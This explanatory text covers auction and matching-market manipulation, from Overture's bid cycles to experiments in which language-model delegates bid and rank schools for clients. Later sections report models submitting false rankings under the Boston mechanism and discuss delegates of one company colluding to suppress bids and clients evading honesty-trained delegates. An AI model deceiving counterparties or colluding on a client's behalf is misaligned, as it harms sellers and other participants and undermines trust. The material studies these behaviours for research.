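In the late 1990s, the company later known as Overture began to auction positions next to search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click for a keyword. Higher bidders got higher positions, and each paid its own bid. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, so unlike students or parents, they could respond to each other within minutes.

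In this invented example, a florist values a click at $5, a gift shop at $4 and a card shop at $1. The top position brings 100 clicks a day and the second brings 60. The card shop keeps its bid at $1.

The gift shop can get the second position for $1.01, and the florist can get the top one for $1.02. The gift shop then bids $1.03 to take the top position, the florist bids $1.04, and so on. When the florist reaches $2.20, the gift shop would have to pay $2.21 to overtake it and would earn 100 × $1.79 = $179. The second position at $1.01 would earn it slightly more, since 60 clicks bring 60 × $2.99 = $179.40. So the gift shop drops its bid to $1.01. The florist now needs only $1.02 to keep the top position, so it lowers its bid too, and the two begin outbidding each other again.

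No pair of bids is stable, because the top bidder wants to pay only a cent more than the rival below. A program can keep changing bids by a cent long after a person would tire of it. In *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) found these cycles in Overture's bidding records, where they form a sawtooth pattern when charted. They estimated that Overture's revenue might have been higher if it had been able to prevent such behaviour.

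In the invented case, the two leading bids average about $1.60 over a cycle, so Overture earns about $257 a day. With truthful bids and VCG payments, the florist would pay $220 for the harm it causes the other two shops and the gift shop would pay $60, totaling $280. The cycle also wastes clicks because the gift shop holds the top position half the time, even though the florist values it more.

Google introduced a different rule in 2002, which Overture later adopted. Each advertiser pays the next-highest bid instead of its own. If the gift shop lowers its bid, the florist's price falls automatically, so the florist has no reason to change its bid and the cycle doesn't start.

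The new rule isn't truthful either. If everybody bids honestly, the florist pays $4 for each of 100 clicks and gains $100. If it bids $3.99 instead, it drops to the second position, pays $1 for each of 60 clicks and gains $240. Overture therefore replaced one manipulable mechanism with another, but bids could settle down under the new one. That stability was very valuable to Overture, even without truthfulness, because its customers had automated their strategies.

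### What the records leave out

Almost all these findings depend on guesses about what participants really wanted. Harvard's survey is an exception, but even there the size of the loss depends on how one reads the data. Some students ranked a course much lower in July than in May, although they had no strategic reason to. Budish and Cantillon estimate in their appendix that manipulation reduced the share of students who got their favourite course from 81.8% to 65.0% if these students had changed their minds, and from 82.7% to 59.7% if they had made mistakes. The survey also covered only five courses, and Budish and Cantillon took the order of the rest from the July rankings, which probably understates how much students lied. The draft did better than serial dictatorship under every reading they tried.

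Most school districts have no such survey. A family that ranks a modest local school first may be playing safe or may like the school. Economists have estimated preferences from rankings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, by assuming that families respond sensibly to their chances of admission. This works if the assumption is right, but it can't reveal how many families fail to find a lie that would help them, since a mistake looks the same as an unusual preference. A designer needs that number to apply the break-even rule. Overture's records have the same gap. An advertiser's highest bid suggests that a click is worth at least that much to it, but doesn't show how much more.

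Budish, Gao and colleagues' search avoids part of this problem because it estimates what a student with given preferences could gain by lying. But it has to treat students' reported preferences as their true ones, and it finds lies that would work without showing whether any student has told them.

Occasionally a ranking alone shows that a participant misreported their preferences. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied applicants in a deferred acceptance mechanism who could rank the same degree programme with and without funding. The funding came with no conditions, and nobody else would see the rankings, so there was no sensible reason to prefer the unfunded place. A large fraction of these highly educated applicants still ranked it higher, and weaker candidates did so more often, even though the organizers had told applicants in several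 ways that honesty was their best policy.

This finding weakens comparisons that assume people report honestly under a strategyproof rule, including the comparison with the simulated serial dictatorship at Harvard. It also means that a gap between what people want and what they report doesn't prove that the mechanism rewarded them for lying.

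## Language models as participants

People who can't find a profitable lie can now ask a large language model (LLM) to look for one. An LLM can read a mechanism's rules and advise a participant, or act as a delegate that reports or bids on the participant's behalf. Experiments with LLMs have mostly used small markets where researchers already know the best strategy, so they test whether a model can identify a profitable lie more than whether it can compute a difficult one.

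### Honesty in matching markets

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had models compete in markets with five applicants and five places. Each model received one applicant's true ranking, along with everyone else's preferences and priorities, and submitted a ranking. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts presented the market as a job search, high school admissions or nursery places, and explained the procedure without naming it or mentioning whether honesty was optimal. Each combination of model, market and mechanism ran 100 times.

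Three of the five mechanisms were deferred acceptance, random serial dictatorship and the Boston mechanism. The fourth, top trading cycles, is strategyproof and lets applicants exchange the priorities they hold at different places. The fifth, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, first runs ordinary deferred acceptance. If an applicant temporarily held a place, kept someone else out of it and later lost it, the mechanism cancels that applicant's claim to the place and runs again. This gives applicants better places but lets them gain from some lies.

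| Mechanism | Is honesty always optimal? | Honest rankings, models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows compare models and people in the same markets with the same instructions, taken from an experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten. The human figures in the last row come from experiments with different instructions, so that comparison is looser. People were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted version than under ordinary deferred acceptance, even though honesty is optimal only under the ordinary version. The models were more honest under the ordinary version, as the theory predicts.

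The Boston mechanism produced by far the fewest honest rankings. Models that misreported often got a place they preferred to the one they would have got if everyone had been honest. This is only suggestive evidence that their own misreports helped them, because the other applicants' misreports also changed the result. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, misreports often backfired.

However, incentives did not fully explain this misreporting. The models also misreported under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism in markets where no applicant could gain by it. Under top trading cycles, where misreporting never helps, Gemini's rate of honest rankings was mostly between 70 and 90%. GPT-5.2 misreported more often when the prompt described the market as a job search.

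### Why another study found more mistakes

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (*Engineering Simplicity*, 30 September 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in markets with four students and four schools with one place each. They report that all four models misreport under deferred acceptance.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the two studies measure honesty. Hoshino and colleagues counted a ranking as honest only if it matched the true one exactly. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of school pairs that a model put in the wrong order. Four schools make six pairs, so the smallest lie, swapping two schools ranked next to each other, counts as an error of one sixth. An average error of 1% could therefore mean that as many as 6% of rankings were false. The last column below applies this conversion, which is not from the paper.

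| Model | Pairs in the wrong order | Honest rankings, at least |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.8% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.6% | 54% |

GPT-4o may therefore have been about as honest as the newer models in the other study. The remaining three models could have been much less honest, or only slightly less honest if they gave few false rankings but those rankings differed greatly from the true order.

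The studies also used different models and prompts. Zhu and colleagues chose older models that still made enough errors to study. They added to the prompt that most applicants seemed to favour certain schools. This doesn't change the best ranking, but it may lead a model to rank popular schools differently. Hoshino and colleagues gave no such hint, although their models had complete information about everyone's preferences.

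Prompt wording alone can change the results considerably. When Zhu and colleagues added a short statement that a rejection only redirects an application, the average error fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompting the model instead to think one step ahead raised the error to 7.8%, and prompting it to consider what others expected it to do raised it to 9.1%. The two studies differ in models, prompts and measures, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributes to the remaining gap between their results.

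A simpler interface didn't remove all the mistakes either. In another version, students answered one at a time whether a particular school was their favourite among those left. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered wrongly in 16 of 194 decisions and Gemma in 3 of 210, while the other two models made no mistakes.

### Bidding like people, and bidding like the textbook

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared language models with people in auctions. In the September 2026 version, they tested five models in auctions with three bidders, all running the same model. The prompt told each bidder what the item was worth to it and asked it to maximize its expected profit.

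The table shows how far bids were from equilibrium on average, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. The human figures are approximate because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from the summary statistics of older experiments.

| Bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
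| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |

GPT-5-mini stood out most in the first-price auction, where it had to work out how far to shade its bids. The model, which dates from August 2025 and spends extra computation on each decision before answering, made almost no errors, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024, made errors about as large as people's.

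GPT-5-mini did less well when the item had the same unknown value for every bidder and each had only a rough estimate of it. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win such auctions and has usually overestimated the value. Its bids were 30% away from the benchmark under first-price rules and 15% away under second-price rules. The model also failed to finish any ascending auction. When repeatedly asked whether to stay in at the current price, it stated the dominant strategy but didn't answer the question, so the experiment recorded no bids.

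The older models' errors suggest that they bid out of habit. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the right bid is 67% of the value in a first-price auction, 100% in a second-price auction, and 200% in a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. According to Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o bid 82%, 88% and 88% of the value, respectively. In its written plans, it mostly recommended bidding a little below the value to leave a profit, whatever the auction's rule.

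More capable models can also mistake one auction format for another. Claude Sonnet 5 always bid its value when Zhu and colleagues described the second-price auction in the usual way. When they instead described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, it often derived the correct bidding formula for a first-price auction. Its bids then differed from its value by $8.70 on average, with values between $0 and $49. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not make this error.

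*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) tested models in a setting closer to commercial use. Programs that act for different companies increasingly communicate through shared standards such as Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025. These standards specify how messages travel but don't make honesty optimal or ensure a good outcome. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials of a VCG-style auction with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so in 3.3% of trials. The item still always went to the bidder who valued it most, because the second model's bids were close to its true values.

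### Recognizing, computing and submitting a lie

A language model acting as a delegate must do three things to lie successfully: recognize that a lie might help, compute one that does, and submit it. An honest report can therefore mean that the model saw no opportunity, couldn't work out a useful lie, or found one and didn't use it. The share of honest reports doesn't show which of these happened.

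In the matching experiments, the models recognized that they could gain by lying under the Boston mechanism and submitted false rankings. A good lie was easy to compute because there were only five places and everybody's preferences were known. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, the models again suspected that lying might benefit them, but they often chose the wrong lie or lied when no lie could help. The designer then faces the guesses that Othman and Sandholm's windfall condition was meant to cover, instead of the honest reports that many other designs assume.

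A better experiment would test each ability separately. Researchers could ask a model whether a profitable lie exists, then ask it to find the best report for a hypothetical applicant, and then have it act for a real one. If it solved the second task but reported honestly in the third, it would have chosen not to lie. Researchers could also compare the same model with and without the ability to run code, to isolate the effect of computing power.

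The final step should measure the actual report, because a model's explanations are an unreliable guide to what it can do. Zhu and colleagues told bidders in a second-price auction that their bid determined whether they won but not what they paid. The average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 written plans repeated this reasoning. When the researchers asked bidders to consider the worst case, the share of plans that mentioned it rose from 2% to 43%, but bids didn't improve measurably. If a plan named an amount, however, the bid was almost always close to it. The plans were therefore a better guide to what a model was about to do than to how well it understood the auction.

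### What a solver can and can't do

None of these experiments measured how well a model equipped with code and a solver finds lies that are hard to compute. A solver is a program that searches systematically for a solution that meets a list of conditions. It can solve many NP-hard problems of moderate size because it can discard large groups of possibilities at once.

The committee example shows how a delegate might use a solver. With fifty people and ten seats, a program that checked a million committees per second could go through all ten billion in less than three hours. A solver needs far less time, because each friendship lets it discard at once the 377 million committees that include both friends. The model only has to recognize that it needs a committee in which no two members are friends, turn the list of friendships into conditions, and run the solver.

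The model doesn't have to be very reliable, because it can quickly check a proposed committee and, if it has made a mistake, correct the conditions and try again. In most of the voting problems described earlier, a manipulator who knows the other ballots can likewise test a false one by counting the votes, even when a false ballot that works is hard to find.

The designer could respond by making the problem larger. If each additional person doubled the search time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more people in the same time. But the designer of an election cannot choose how many candidates stand, and Walsh's program took only three minutes on an old desktop computer for 128 candidates. The split contracts offer even less protection, since a model could easily write a program that combines all the clauses.

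Cryptographic problems are different because their designers can choose the size and draw the instance at random. A 128-bit secret key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The problem is believed to be hard for almost every key, so a delegate with a solver has no advantage unless it finds a better method than the known ones.

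Few mechanisms can use this kind of hardness, because finding the lie must be as hard as finding the key, while honest reporting must stay easy. Elkind and Lipmaa's scheme falls short, since a manipulator can find a convenient schedule by trial and error. The hidden committee comes closer because it relies on a conjecture about typical cases, but it needs a very large group and a particular pattern of friendships. Cryptography may be more useful for keeping ballots secret until everyone has voted, which limits a manipulator's information rather than their computing time.

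### The delegate as the program in the proof

The proof of the revelation principle uses a hypothetical program that learns each participant's type and plays the best strategy for that type. A capable language model acting as a participant's delegate does the same job. The participant describes their true preferences, and the delegate works out what to submit. The participant has no reason to mislead the delegate, because a delegate with false information would pursue the wrong outcome.

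If all participants use such delegates and the delegates reach an equilibrium, the old mechanism and the delegates together amount to a truthful direct mechanism, with the same outcome as the one constructed in the proof. The designer can no longer gain from lies that participants would have missed. In the committee example, welfare falls back to that of the best truthful mechanism, but it could fall lower if the designer relied on the break-even rule.

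GPT-4o bid 82% of its value in first-price auctions with three bidders, while GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly two thirds. If winning bids follow these proportions, a seller whose bidders all switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini would lose about 19% of revenue, with no change in the rules or the bidders' preferences. The 19% figure is a rough calculation and does not come from any of the studies.

The choice of mechanism still matters even if delegates play perfectly. Delegates do the computing that the designer would otherwise have to do, which helps if the designer can't solve the problem. But each client's delegate may repeat the same work, whereas a truthful mechanism does it once. Clients must also trust the company that runs the delegate with their true preferences. In the proof, participants trust a single mediator who has committed to a published rule, but a company that runs delegates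 has made no such commitment and may also work for the client's rivals or the seller.

### When some delegates are better than others

The argument so far assumes that every delegate plays well. Suppose instead that some play badly in a first-price auction between two bidders, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A weak delegate bids 82% of its client's value, as GPT-4o did with three bidders. A strong delegate knows how its rival bids and chooses the best response, which is to bid half its client's value whether that rival is weak or strong. The following figures are calculations, not experimental results.

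| Delegates | Seller's average revenue | Expected gain of a bidder with value 0.8 | Item goes to the bidder who values it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 0.55 | 0.12 each | Never |
| One weak, one strong | 0.46 | 0.14 (weak), 0.20 (strong) | About 20% of the time |
| Both strong | 0.33 | 0.32 each | Never |

The seller loses each time a bidder gets a better delegate. Inequality between delegates also makes the allocation worse, because the weak delegate sometimes outbids a rival who values the item more. But this inequality may not last, because upgrading to a strong delegate raises the expected gain of a bidder with value 0.8 from 0.12 to 0.20 against a rival with a weak delegate, and from 0.14 to 0.32 against a rival with a strong one. As long as strong delegates cost less than the increase, bidders will adopt them, and the outcome will approach that of the truthful mechanism.

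In this auction, a bidder with a weak delegate benefits when the rival gets a strong one, because a strong delegate bids less. But in school choice, if only some families have delegates that find profitable lies under Boston's old mechanism with strict priorities, the other families may be worse off than under deferred acceptance until they get equally good delegates.

A truthful mechanism reduces this inequality but doesn't eliminate it. In Zhu and colleagues' second-price auctions, Gemma bid $5.30 below its value on average, so its clients would miss some profitable purchases. In an ascending auction with the same winner and price, the average error was $0.30. The designer of a truthful mechanism can also explain in a sentence why honesty is safe, as Zhu and colleagues did when they nearly eliminated errors in deferred acceptance. A designer who hopes that participants will miss a profitable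 lie can't honestly offer the same reassurance.

### Many clients of the same model

If many participants use the same model, their delegates may reach an equilibrium more easily, since each can predict what the others will do. In Shah and colleagues' auctions, for example, GPT-5-mini faced only copies of itself, so the results don't show how it would bid against people or other models.

Copies of a model can also make identical choices when participants need to make different ones. Suppose three families value Elm School at 10, Oak School at 9 and Pine School at 0, each school has one place, and the Boston mechanism uses a lottery instead of priorities. If all three families use the same delegate and it always ranks Elm first and Oak second, each child is equally likely to get each school, and each family's expected value is about 6.3. But a family could switch to a delegate that ranks Oak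 first and be certain of getting Oak, which it values at 9. If the shared delegate always ranks Oak first instead, a family could switch to one that ranks Elm first and be certain of getting Elm.

So no fixed ranking is an equilibrium for identical delegates with identical clients. They would have to randomize, ranking Elm first about 58% of the time and Oak first otherwise. Each family then expects 6.3, the same as under deferred acceptance with a lottery. This result agrees with the delegation argument, but only if the model randomizes in the right proportions and its copies randomize independently. Language models can be repetitive. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, about 40% of the written plans were exact duplicates of another plan by the same model with the same instructions and value.

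Delegating to a predictable model also gives away information. Many voting rules resist manipulation in practice because voters don't know how others will vote. A participant who knows which model rivals use can run it on the rivals' likely preferences and see what it would submit. This removes the uncertainty about how rivals turn preferences into reports, but the participant still doesn't know the rivals' true preferences.

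Clients of the same company could also gain by acting together. Suppose the only two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 10 and 8. If both bid honestly, the first pays 8. If the same company runs both delegates, it can have the second bid nothing, so the first gets the item free and can compensate the second. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that nobody gains by lying alone. The seller then earns less than under the truthful mechanism, so the delegation argument no longer predicts the outcome.

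### Which equilibrium the delegates choose

In the revelation principle's proof, the designer picks the equilibrium, but independent delegates have to find one themselves. In Conitzer's first-price auction with three equilibria, capable delegates could end up in any of them, including the two in which the winner is random. Delegates from different companies might also aim for different equilibria and reach none.

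Shared training material could help delegates converge. Hoshino and colleagues found that models sometimes named a mechanism or its dominant strategy when the prompt mentioned neither, which suggests that the models had learned about it from published texts. Hoshino and colleagues recommend that designers publish explanations of a mechanism's properties for models to draw on. A designer could also recommend an equilibrium, and delegates would have a reason to follow it if they expected others to.

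This won't help a designer who wants delegates to miss a profitable lie. A recommendation to be honest is self-enforcing only when honesty is an equilibrium. When it isn't, a delegate that can compute its best response will find the profitable lie. A new mechanism may confuse models for a while because their training data doesn't cover it, but Claude Sonnet 5's mistakes in a familiar auction show that a confused model doesn't necessarily report honestly.

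### Delegates trained to be honest

A developer could train a model not to misreport its client's preferences, even when it has identified a lie that would benefit the client. This training would affect only the last of the three abilities. If every delegate behaved this way and clients couldn't get around the training, a manipulable mechanism would receive honest reports and the designer would keep the whole gain. The program in the proof would then no longer describe the delegates.

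The models in the matching experiments showed no such restraint under the Boston mechanism. What honesty requires is also unclear in many mechanisms. In a first-price auction, someone who values an item at $100 might normally bid $67, and nobody takes the bid as a statement of that value. A school ranking looks more like a statement of preferences, but many parents treat it as a move in a game. A rule against deceiving people might therefore forbid a false ranking but not the low bid, although both are manipulations in the technical sense.

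Clients can also get around an honest delegate by giving it false preferences. The delegate reports them as given, so the client is in the same position as in the original mechanism. The client still has to find a profitable lie, but another model or an ordinary solver can do that. The client could even ask the honest model which ranking gives the best chance of a good school, then submit that ranking personally. Training a model not to lie for its client would prevent this only if the model also refused to give such advice.

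Competition adds to the pressure on developers. Under the Boston mechanism, a family whose delegate refuses to rank a safer school above the family's favorite may lose a place to a family whose delegate agrees to do so. If clients can compare results, they have a reason to switch, and the honest delegates' remaining clients then face more rivals who report strategically.

The designer could instead require everybody to use an approved delegate. Checking the delegate's messages would not be enough to enforce honesty, because a false valuation in the correct format looks the same as a true one. This limits the program Albayaydh and Zhao propose, which inspects messages between delegates and repairs those that break the rules of a negotiation. The designer would have to control the delegate and prevent clients from giving it false preferences. If the approved delegate plays the best strategy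 for its clients, they have no reason to lie to it. The designer is then running the program from the proof and has a truthful mechanism.
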